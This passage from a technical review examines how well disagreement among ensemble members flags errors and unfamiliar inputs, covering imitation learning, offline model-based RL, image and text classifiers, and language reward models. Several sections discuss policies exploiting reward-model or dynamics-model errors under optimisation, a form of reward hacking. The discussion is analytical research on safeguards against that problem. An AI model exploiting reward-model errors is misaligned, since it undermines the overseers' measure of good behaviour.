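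### What the guarantee assumes

Brantley and colleagues prove that their method avoids the $T^2$ growth when a quantity called $\kappa$ is small. To define it, choose any set of states $U$, which should contain the states that the expert covers well. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. Then

$$\alpha(U)=\max_{\pi}\,\sup_{s\in U}\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)},\qquad \beta(U)=\min_{s\notin U,\;a} C(s,a),\qquad \kappa=\min_{U}\frac{\alpha(U)}{\beta(U)} .$$

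The numerator $\alpha$ measures how much more often some policy could visit a state in $U$ than the expert does. The denominator $\beta$ is the lowest variance that the ensemble gives to any action outside $U$. If the expert covers $U$ well and the members disagree everywhere else, $\kappa$ is small. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ then has an expected cost of

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+3u\kappa\varepsilon T,$$

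where $u$ is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ now measures how far training falls short of the best possible policy. The proof assumes that the policy network can represent the expert. It also uses the raw variance rather than the clipped cost of the experiments.

A problem with three states illustrates the bound. Each episode starts in state 0. The correct action leads to state 1, where the expert stays for the rest of the episode, and the wrong action leads to state 2, which the expert never visits. A cloned policy could make the wrong first move with probability $\varepsilon T$ and still have an average error of only $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, because the expert is in state 0 for only one of every $T$ steps. The policy has no data for state 2 and may choose wrongly at every step there, so the expected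 number of mistakes is about $\varepsilon T^2$.

Now let $U$ contain states 0 and 1. No policy can visit either of them more often than the expert does, so $\alpha=1$. Only state 2 lies outside $U$. Brantley and colleagues assume that, without data, each member's probability for an action there is a uniform random draw between 0 and 1, which has variance 1/12, so $\kappa$ is at most about 12. One wrong action adds 1 to the total cost, so $u=1$ and the bound is $36\varepsilon T$. With 500 steps and $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000, the upper bound on extra cost is 1.8, compared with 25 for cloning. The bound is lower than cloning's for any episode longer than 36 steps.

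The 1/12 depends on the members guessing independently in state 2. Suppose instead that they all extrapolate to the same probabilities there. If state 2 stays outside $U$, $\beta$ is zero, and if it moves into $U$, $\alpha$ is infinite because the expert never visits it. Either way, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore shows what follows if the members disagree in unfamiliar states, but it gives no reason to expect that neural networks will.

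### Results in games and simulated robots

Brantley and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games, using 1 to 20 demonstrations from pretrained agents. It beat cloning in most of the games, often by a wide margin. They also report results without the cloning updates for three games. The scores below are for three demonstrations.

| Game | Cloning alone | Disagreement cost and cloning | Disagreement cost alone |
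|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 257.0 | 555.7 | 102.1 |
| Breakout | 2.7 | 286.7 | 78.3 |
| Beam Rider | 689.7 | 2,033.4 | 538.4 |

The disagreement cost alone did worse than cloning in two of the three games. Replacing the clipped cost with the raw variance lowered the Breakout score from 286.7 to 70.9.

The gains were much smaller on six continuous-control tasks, in which the policy sets quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. Cloning matched the expert in several tasks with only three demonstrations, so there was little drift to correct. The disagreement cost clearly helped only on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, with one, three or five demonstrations. Brantley, Sun and Henaff say in the notes to their code that a normalisation bug made the expert's demonstrations worse than they should have been. Both methods learned from the same demonstrations, so the bug did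 not necessarily favour either.

Two later studies reran the method. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) reports the same contrast between the two kinds of task. With one demonstration, the method raised the average Breakout score from 5 to 355. In a lunar-landing task with continuous controls, it raised the score from 194 to 257 with one demonstration, but lowered it from 232 to 228 with 20.

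Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, used the disagreement reward without the cloning updates. They also replaced the ensemble with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to get several different predictions. Plain cloning scored higher on three of four simulated robots, with the largest gap on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where it scored 509 and the disagreement reward scored −1,416. On Walker2D, the disagreement reward scored 591 and cloning scored 220. Dropout had worked about as well as an ensemble in the Atari tests of Brantley and colleagues, so the missing cloning updates are the more likely cause of the lower scores. The reinforcement learning set-up may also have contributed, because two unrelated methods also scored about −1,400 on HalfCheetah.

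All these scores measure whether training against disagreement produces a better policy, not how reliably disagreement picks out unfamiliar states. In the Atari runs, the disagreement penalty fell as the score rose. This would happen if disagreement detected unfamiliar states, but it is indirect evidence.

### When the signal stops varying

Petrazzini and Antonelo examined the disagreement signal itself in CarRacing, a game where a policy sees the track from above and controls steering and a combined throttle and brake. They again used five ensemble members and a threshold at the 98th percentile. The demonstrations came from one of two experts. One sampled its actions from a normal distribution, and the game clipped any that were out of range. The other used a Beta distribution, which produces only valid actions. The policies being trained also used either a normal or a Beta distribution.

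The table shows the best average score of either version over 100 new tracks, with actions sampled from the policy's distribution. A score above 900 counts as solving the game.

| Expert's actions | Demonstrations | Cloning | Disagreement, best checkpoint | Change | Disagreement, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 1 | 216 | 348 | +61% | 143 |
| Beta | 1 | 161 | 341 | +112% | 184 |
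| Clipped | 20 | 758 | 802 | +6% | 241 |
| Beta | 20 | 794 | 738 | −7% | 267 |

Disagreement helped most when there was only one demonstration, which left large gaps in the data. The 112% gain in that setting is somewhat inflated, because it falls to 76% when compared with a cloned policy that always took its average action, which scored 194. With 20 demonstrations, the differences are small enough that chance differences between tracks could explain them. Petrazzini and Antonelo also trained each configuration only once, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

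A more serious problem is that they chose the best checkpoints by game score, saving the policy whenever its average over the last ten episodes reached a new high. Imitation learning is meant for tasks where no such score is available. Policies trained to the end, about three million steps, did worse than cloning in three of the four settings. The normal policy with 20 clipped demonstrations fell from 802 to 218. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward did not prevent the decline. A developer using only the disagreement signal could not have known when to stop training.

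For the Beta policies, the signal also became nearly constant. The variance stayed below the threshold for most of each episode, even when the car drove badly or left the track, so almost every step earned a reward of +1. With so little variation in reward, reinforcement learning has almost no basis for preferring one action to another, but the updates still move the policy away from its cloned starting point. Petrazzini and Antonelo attribute the problem to a mismatch between the Beta policy and the ensemble, whose members were all Gaussian policies.

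The disagreement formula may have contributed. Each member predicts an average steering and throttle command, and $\Sigma(s)$ is the covariance matrix of these predictions across the five members. The score for an action is $a^\top\Sigma(s)\,a$, which grows with the square of the action's size. If the members' steering predictions have a variance of 0.04, steering fully to one side with zero throttle scores 0.04, but steering a tenth as far scores 0.0004. Coasting with both controls at zero always scores zero, however much the members disagree.

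### Choosing which behaviour people should judge

The ensembles so far compared actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead used disagreement among reward models, and for a different purpose. They trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Human judgements were expensive, so they used the disagreement to look for the most informative pairs to ask about.

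Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on bootstrap samples of the comparisons. For each new batch, they collected ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed. Each reward model predicted which clip a person would prefer, and they sent people the pairs with the highest variance in these predictions. Adding a constant offset to a model's rewards does not affect this variance, because the two clips are of equal length and the offset cancels out.

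With 700 human judgements per task, the full system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight robotics tasks. To isolate the effect of disagreement, Christiano and colleagues compared selection by disagreement with random selection. They used automatic labels based on the true reward and averaged over five runs for robotics and three for Atari. The effect varied by task, and in some tasks selection by disagreement produced a worse policy than random selection.

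They call the method a crude approximation and say that pairs should ideally be selected by the expected value of the answer. The reward models can disagree about a pair that isn't worth asking about, for instance if the clips show odd behaviour that the policy would soon abandon anyway. The mixed results therefore don't show that disagreement fails to find errors, because correcting those errors may not have helped the policy. Later researchers have tried the same idea for choosing text comparisons.

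### Disagreement against true prediction errors

Offline model-based reinforcement learning provides a more direct test. Researchers train a dynamics model on a fixed set of recordings to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. They then train a policy inside the model's predictions, without access to the real environment. The policy can exploit the dynamics model's errors, much as a language model can exploit a reward model's. The usual defence is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

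$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In theory, $u$ should be the model's true error, but that is unknown during training, so researchers substitute a measure such as the standard deviation across an ensemble. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), such penalties are still typical.

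Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several measures of uncertainty with the true prediction error on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They tested each ensemble on recordings from policies that had not produced its training data. The rank correlation between ensemble standard deviation and error was 0.82 for HalfCheetah and 0.79 for Hopper, where 1 means that both rank the predictions identically.

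They then tested the ensembles under optimisation by training policies inside the model without a penalty, choosing the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns, and replaying those policies' actions in the simulator. The correlation stayed at 0.79 for Hopper but fell to 0.61 for HalfCheetah. The signal can therefore weaken on the inputs that optimisation selects, although it was still informative there.

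Their standard deviation includes both the noise that each member predicts and the disagreement between members. The largest distance between two members' predictions, which measures only disagreement, did slightly worse, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.77 on other policies' recordings and 0.58 and 0.75 under optimisation.

Lu and colleagues also measured error and unfamiliarity separately. They marked the 10% of steps with the largest prediction errors and, separately, the 10% farthest from any recorded state and action. They then compared pairs of one marked and one unmarked step. The ensemble's standard deviation was higher on the marked step in 90% of pairs for large errors and 79% for distance from the data. Some inputs far from the data had low uncertainty, and the dynamics model can be accurate on such inputs. A penalty on disagreement can therefore let a policy enter new situations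 that the model predicts well, which a penalty on distance would discourage.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five dynamics models that predict image features in a running task, and found that their disagreement did not track their error when actions were random. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 for actions from a policy trained on the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, for random actions. The five models shared one frozen, pretrained image network, so they could differ only in what they had learned on top of it. Two other families of models, each with three separately trained runs, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 on tests that mixed familiar and unfamiliar conditions. These families also differed from the first in design, so the shared network may not explain the failure.

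Disagreement can rank errors correctly and still badly understate their size. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, built a five-member dynamics model for a four-legged robot and penalised the policy for disagreement among the members. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the model they released. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the number of steps since the start of the prediction did, so the correlation was not only due to later predictions being worse.

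If the disagreement were the right size, about 68% of errors would be smaller than one standard deviation. After 100 steps, only 4.6% were. The shortfall grew with the length of the prediction, so a single larger $\lambda$ could not correct it at every length. To be the right size, the standard deviation had to be multiplied by 6.6 after one step and by 42 after 368 steps.

This was partly because the released code fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, which kept the members' predictions from diverging. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. The members also shared 89% of their parameters. In a separate test, Singh trained whole networks independently, which reduced the ratio of error to disagreement by a factor of 1.8. These networks also had more parameters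 in total, which may explain some of the gain. All these measurements come from one robot and one small dataset.

### From control to language

Brantley and colleagues suggested applying their disagreement penalty to text generation, where errors can lead a language model away from its training data and make the text less coherent. The closest equivalent of their method would be to train several language models on the same examples and measure how much their next-word probabilities differ. An ensemble of reward models instead compares scores for a finished response.

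Imitation learning and RLHF also have different goals. In imitation learning the expert defines correct behaviour, so returning to the expert's states is nearly always an improvement. RLHF is supposed to improve on the starting policy, even where that leads to unfamiliar responses. The results of Lu and colleagues are more relevant here because they measured error separately from distance. But their dynamics models learned from recorded next states, which fix the scale of every prediction, so the predictions lacked the arbitrary offsets of reward models.

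Christiano and colleagues tested disagreement among reward models as a way to choose questions, but not as a warning of error. Their reward models started from random weights, as did most of the ensembles in control. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that changing only the seed produced a diverse set of reward functions for control tasks. Language reward models have much more in common because they usually share a pretrained network. The closest parallels in control are the robot ensemble whose members shared 89% of their parameters and the image-based models that shared a pretrained network. Disagreement in the robot ensemble was far too small, and disagreement among the image-based models did not track error under random actions.

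## Does disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs in image and text classification?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as ten kinds of object in a photograph. Its last step, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Supporters of using disagreement among reward models as a signal cite two classification papers, one on images and one on text, but neither measures disagreement among ordinary ensemble members. In other experiments that do measure it, disagreement rises on unfamiliar images, mostly where a single classifier's prediction is already uncertain.

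### Classifiers trained to be unsure

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, trained five image classifiers, each with a different fifth of the classes left out. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained each classifier to label 80 classes and used pictures from the other 20 as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs.

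The training measured uncertainty by entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. Entropy is zero when a classifier puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Each classifier minimised

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\beta\,\max\big(0,\; m+\bar H_{\text{in}}-\bar H_{\text{out}}\big),$$

where $\bar H_{\text{in}}$ is the average entropy on the classes it was learning, $\bar H_{\text{out}}$ is the average on the classes left out, and the margin $m$ was 0.4. If the two averages are 0.3 and 0.5, the second term is $0.2\beta$, so training pushes them further apart. The term disappears once the gap reaches 0.4. Vyas and colleagues included this limit because the networks overfitted when they simply maximised the gap.

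The method scores a new image by adding each classifier's highest probability to its negative entropy, then averaging the sum over the five classifiers. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar. The method also uses two steps from ODIN, a single-network detector that was the best at the time. It flattens the probabilities, and it alters the image slightly to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

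The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. DenseNet and Wide ResNet are network designs, both trained here on CIFAR-100.

| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet, ODIN | DenseNet, five classifiers | Wide ResNet, ODIN | Wide ResNet, five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (TinyImageNet, resized) | 44.3% | 20.5% | 55.9% | 24.5% |
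| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 44.0% | 16.2% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| Uniform noise | 0.5% | 79.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.2% | 38.5% | 1.0% | 98.3% |

The five classifiers were much better on real photographs and much worse on random noise. The noise results also depended heavily on how the classes were divided. Over five random divisions, the Wide ResNet ensemble accepted 48% of the uniform noise on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points.

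Most of the gain came from the training loss. When Vyas and colleagues replaced it with an extra "unfamiliar" class, the chance that a familiar image scored higher than an unfamiliar one fell from 95.7% to 69.0%. They also tuned the method on a separate set of unfamiliar photographs, which gave it some information about unfamiliar images before testing.

The score doesn't measure disagreement, because it averages the members' uncertainty without comparing their predictions. If all five classifiers spread their probability evenly, the score marks the image as unfamiliar even though they agree perfectly. It marks the image as familiar when each classifier puts 99% on a different class, although they then disagree strongly.

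Leaving out classes should even make disagreement higher on familiar pictures than on unfamiliar ones. On a familiar picture, four classifiers might give the correct class a probability near 1, while the fifth, which was never trained on that class, gives it 0. The variance is then about 0.16. On an unfamiliar picture, all five should give every class a low probability, so the variance is close to zero.

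### A text benchmark without disagreement

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark of five text tasks, including sentiment analysis and the detection of toxic comments. Each task has one dataset for training and three from different sources for testing. The paper measures accuracy and a related score called F1, but does not test disagreement.

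BOSS offers evidence that the inputs least like the training data are not always the ones a model gets wrong. When choosing the datasets, Yuan and colleagues measured how similar each candidate was to the training data, on a scale where identical datasets score 100. They then trained a language model to classify Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and it was right on 90.9% of new Amazon reviews. Yelp reviews had a similarity of 49.2, and accuracy on them was 89.3%. DynaSent, a set of short sentences partly written to fool classifiers, had a higher similarity of 57.3, but accuracy on it was only 47.4%. A detector based on this similarity would have given a stronger warning about Yelp than about DynaSent, even though the classifier was much more accurate on Yelp.

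Accuracy on familiar text did not reliably predict accuracy on unfamiliar text either. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. As its accuracy on the familiar dataset improved, its accuracy on a harder dataset first fell and then rose.

### Ensembles under growing shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ordinary ensembles of ten networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They compared these with several alternatives, including single networks, dropout and temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out familiar data. They shifted the images gradually by applying 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths.

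Ensembles were the most accurate method under shift on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They also had the lowest calibration error when the shift was large, but every method's calibration worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling calibrated predictions well on familiar held-out images but much less well on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

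For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then tested them on the other ten topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble's predictions had consistently higher entropy on the other ten topics than on the familiar ones. These networks had a single layer of 32 units, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

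An approximate Bayesian method did better than the ensembles on shifted images of handwritten digits, and dropout gave more accurate probabilities than the ensembles on advertising data once more than 60% of the categorical values had been scrambled. Most methods were highly confident about images that did not belong to any of the digit classes.

Ovadia and colleagues computed entropy from the ensemble's average prediction, so high entropy on unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that the members disagreed. Suppose four classifiers choose between two classes. If each gives both classes 50%, the average is 50–50 and there is no disagreement. The average is also 50–50 if two are certain of one class and two are certain of the other, but then all the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

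### Does disagreement add anything to one network's uncertainty?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two sources. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a member gives to class $c$, and let bars denote averages over the members. Then

$$1-\sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2}=\sum_c \mathrm{Var}(p_c)+\overline{\Big(1-\sum_c p_c^2\Big)} .$$

The left side is the ensemble's uncertainty. The first term on the right is disagreement, measured as variance, and the second is the average of the members' own uncertainties. The left side is 0.5 in both examples above. It comes entirely from the members' own uncertainty when all four classifiers give 50–50 probabilities, and entirely from disagreement when two are certain of one class and two are certain of the other.

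Abe and colleagues tested five-member ensembles, using ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted test images included photographs from other sources and artificially distorted images. The members' predictions tended to vary more on the shifted images.

They then compared familiar and shifted images on which the members' own uncertainty was the same, and the difference almost vanished. The remaining difference was a few percentage points at most, or not statistically significant. If a developer already knows how unsure the members are on average, measuring their disagreement barely helps detect shifted images.

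Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference behaves differently, with higher variance on unfamiliar data even after allowing for noise in the observations. They conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true draws from the posterior, which weakens one of the main theoretical reasons for taking disagreement as a sign of ignorance.

Abe and colleagues also asked whether one larger network could replace an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly the same average squared error in their predicted probabilities, about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The two approaches mostly improved predictions on the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76. Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble's performance, but not every larger network does. Ovadia and colleagues found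 that doubling a network's width did not help under medium or heavy distortion. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve accuracy.

Newer research on vision models also suggests that a single network contains much of the information that disagreement provides. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) trained a predictor to estimate how much several models' internal representations of an image would disagree, using the representation from just one model. Trained on ImageNet, the predictor also worked on nine other datasets and on shifted versions of ImageNet, though it worked better on some than on others. A representation from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, helped predict disagreement among other models. This does not test whether disagreement reveals errors, because models can represent an image differently and still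 give it the same label.

### When disagreement matches the error rate

Abe and colleagues' main test concerns unfamiliar inputs, but other studies have examined whether disagreement reveals how often classifiers are wrong. Two networks that each misclassify 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% of them, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same image.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the rate at which two networks disagree is close to the error rate in practice, even when both were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In one experiment, they trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for each way of making the networks differ.

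| What differed between networks | Test error | Disagreement rate | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 points | 0.044 |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 points | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 points | 0.098 |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 points | 0.101 |

Networks trained on the same data disagreed less often than they erred, so their disagreement rate underestimated their error rate. Networks trained on separate data gave a closer estimate, which was slightly too high.

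Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, found that the networks' design also affects how much they disagree. The average disagreement between pairs of members, divided by the members' average error, was 76.7% for 30 networks of one design and 94.6% for 30 networks of different designs, which their search had selected to work well together.

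Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Imagine training a two-class classifier many times with new seeds, and take all the images for which a share $q$ of the networks choose class A. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

The ensemble is calibrated if class A is correct for a share $q$ of these images. A randomly chosen network errs with probability $1-q$ when A is correct and $q$ when it is not. Its overall error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. With $q=0.8$, both are 32%.

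Now suppose 80% of the networks choose class A, but A is correct for only 60% of the images. Disagreement is still 32%, but the error rises to $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.8=44\%$. If every network chooses A and A is correct only 60% of the time, disagreement is zero and the error is 40%. Calibration therefore rules out networks that are wrong together too often. For imperfectly calibrated ensembles, Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed the calibration error in the last column of their results.

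The equality holds for averages over a dataset but can fail badly for individual images. Earlier experiments by Nakkiran and Bansal had shown that disagreement is higher than error for many images and lower for many others, but these differences happen to cancel out in the average.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement still matches error when the style of the images changes, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for nine of the twelve changes of style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. The match was often closer for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch, which is some evidence that shared pretraining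 doesn't always make networks agree too much for their disagreement to indicate error.

### Calibration fails where the warning matters

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the explanation is circular in practice. Researchers measure disagreement to estimate error without labels, but they need labels to check calibration on new data. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

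Calibration does not stay the same on new data, so a developer cannot rely on it to avoid the problem. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on a related set containing images from ImageNet. Within each set, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. It was also worse overall on the set with ImageNet images. The calibration guarantee is therefore weakest for the inputs that a warning signal should catch.

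In this experiment, disagreement could still rank groups of images by how often the networks got them wrong. The error rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between the two was roughly constant, but calibration does not explain this relationship.

Kirsch and Gal also show that the disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty, not just epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). Suppose an image is truly ambiguous and every network gives each of two classes a probability between 49% and 51%. The networks nearly agree on the probabilities, but the disagreement rate counts only each network's top choice. If half the networks choose one class and half the other, random pairs will disagree about 50% of the time. More training data would not resolve the ambiguity, so this disagreement is a poor sign of epistemic uncertainty.

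### Bounding the error with a dissenting classifier

Instead of relying on whatever disagreement random seeds produce, one can train a classifier to disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use this to put an upper limit on a classifier's error on unlabelled new data. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The bound is

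$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on familiar data}+\big(D_{\text{new}}-D_{\text{familiar}}\big)+\text{sampling allowance},$$

where $D$ is the rate at which the critic and the classifier disagree. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error on familiar data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar inputs and 33% of new ones. The limit is 35% plus the allowance, which is about 3.4 points for 10,000 inputs of each kind at 99% confidence.

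The critic represents a possible version of the true labels that fits the familiar data nearly as well as the classifier does. If even the simple critic that disagrees most with the classifier on the new data rarely disagrees, the classifier's error there is probably low. The bound assumes that the classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases from familiar to new data by no more than its disagreement with the critic does.

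Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 groups of image datasets. It held in 98.9% of cases for ordinary training methods. Four existing methods for estimating accuracy, none based on disagreement between networks, gave an error estimate at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. But the bound was less precise. It differed from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method.

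The bound held in only 75% of cases when the network had been trained to represent familiar and new data similarly. The critic then has little information for telling them apart, because its only input is the classifier's outputs. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure from their assumption.

Testing on artificial distortions can make all such methods look better than they are. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways to predict accuracy without labels, including one based on agreement between models. It used 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, only two of which were text. Most methods did well on artificial distortions, which earlier studies had used most, and poorly on natural changes such as a different camera location or image style. A policy's drift during reinforcement learning is not an artificial distortion, so the favourable results on blurred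 images are weak evidence that disagreement would detect it.

### How a reward score differs from a class probability

Classification results support only the claim that separately trained networks tend to disagree more on shifted inputs and that, over a whole dataset, their disagreement roughly follows their error rate. This claim is harder to apply to reward models because reward scores have arbitrary offsets, whereas class probabilities share a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The closest equivalent of a class probability is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer one response to another. The closest equivalent of the disagreement rate is how often two reward models rank a pair of responses differently, not the standard deviation of scores for a single response.

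A class probability also indicates uncertainty. If a classifier gives its top class 51%, its prediction is clearly uncertain, but an ordinary reward model's score of 2.4 doesn't indicate how uncertain that score is. Abe and colleagues found that disagreement adds little to the members' own uncertainty, but this doesn't settle whether disagreement is useful for reward models, which may have no such uncertainty measure. The good results of image ensembles are also weaker support for using disagreement among reward models than they seem, since much of their success may come from information that a single reward score lacks.

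The calibration condition can be applied to pairs of responses, but it may not hold for them, because the single reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested was less well calibrated on translated responses. An ensemble might be better calibrated, but checking this would require new human judgements.

Optimisation creates a further difficulty because it favours responses with high scores. Suppose three reward models score 100 responses. They agree on scores that are far too high for ten bad responses, and they disagree about ten others whose average scores are correct. The rates of disagreement and error are both 10%, so a test that compares only these rates across the whole set would look perfect. Yet disagreement identifies none of the errors, and best-of-n selection will favour the ten bad responses.

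## Does disagreement predict the errors of language reward models?

A useful warning signal must identify the particular responses that a reward model misjudges, not just match its overall error rate. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement among fine-tuned reward models was only weakly related to their error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label also worked no better than choosing at random. Later methods that use disagreement have reduced the number of labels needed, in some cases tenfold, but part of that saving has other causes.

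### A test against known probabilities

A reward model's error is hard to measure from human labels alone. If the model gives one summary a 70% chance of winning a comparison and the annotator picks the other, the prediction may still have been right. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and used it as an oracle, a stand-in for human judgement with known probabilities. They drew new labels at random according to the oracle's probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons with these labels. They then checked the ensembles' predictions against the oracle's probabilities.

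Gleave and Irving used a version of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons with 92,858 training pairs and 50,719 test pairs of Reddit summaries. They used another 2,284 pairs of news summaries as an out-of-distribution test. Every ensemble was a fine-tune ensemble, whose members started from the same small version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving gave each member a new final layer with random weights and then fine-tuned the whole network. For bootstrapping, they gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, separately for each member, and kept those weights throughout training. Each member therefore learned from about half the comparisons, counted double.

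They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities that the first summary in a pair is better, and error as the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities and the oracle's. Both measures compare two summaries, so the arbitrary offset in each member's scores cancels out. They therefore did not test the standard deviation of scores for a single response.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. At a correlation of 0.36, disagreement explained about 13% of the variance in error. Larger networks did modestly better. Bootstrapping seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

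Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that thousands of members might be enough, but this seems doubtful. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 42 of them has a random error of only about 11%, compared with about 50% for three. Adding more members would reduce this error further, but going from three to 42 already removes most of it.

The oracle probably makes disagreement look like a better signal of error than it would be in practice. The oracle is itself a reward model, so any mistake about human preferences that it shares with the ensemble isn't counted as an error, and disagreement cannot reveal these shared mistakes.

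### How weak is a correlation of 0.36?

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not have a correlation of 1 with error. Suppose each error is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, and disagreement exactly equals that distribution's standard deviation. Some highly uncertain predictions will still be nearly right by luck. If about two-thirds of the pairs have an uncertainty between half and twice the median, the correlation would be roughly 0.5. If uncertainty varies less from pair to pair, the correlation would be lower.

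A correlation of 0.36 could therefore mean that disagreement estimates uncertainty badly, or that the pairs don't differ much in how uncertain they are. In both cases, disagreement is a poor warning of error on any single pair.

Another effect pushes the correlation up. A given change in the score difference moves a Bradley-Terry probability most when that probability is near 50%. If the members' score differences for a pair have a standard deviation of $s$, and their scores are off by $\delta$ on average, then for small values

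$$\text{standard deviation of the probabilities}\approx p(1-p)\,s,\qquad \text{KL error}\approx \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability. With $s$ and $\delta$ both 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.10 at a probability of 50% and 0.019 at 95%. The error falls from 0.020 to 0.004. Disagreement and error would therefore rise and fall together even if the members' scores differed equally, and were equally wrong, on every pair. Some of the 0.36 may only reflect how close a prediction was to 50%, which a single reward model already shows.

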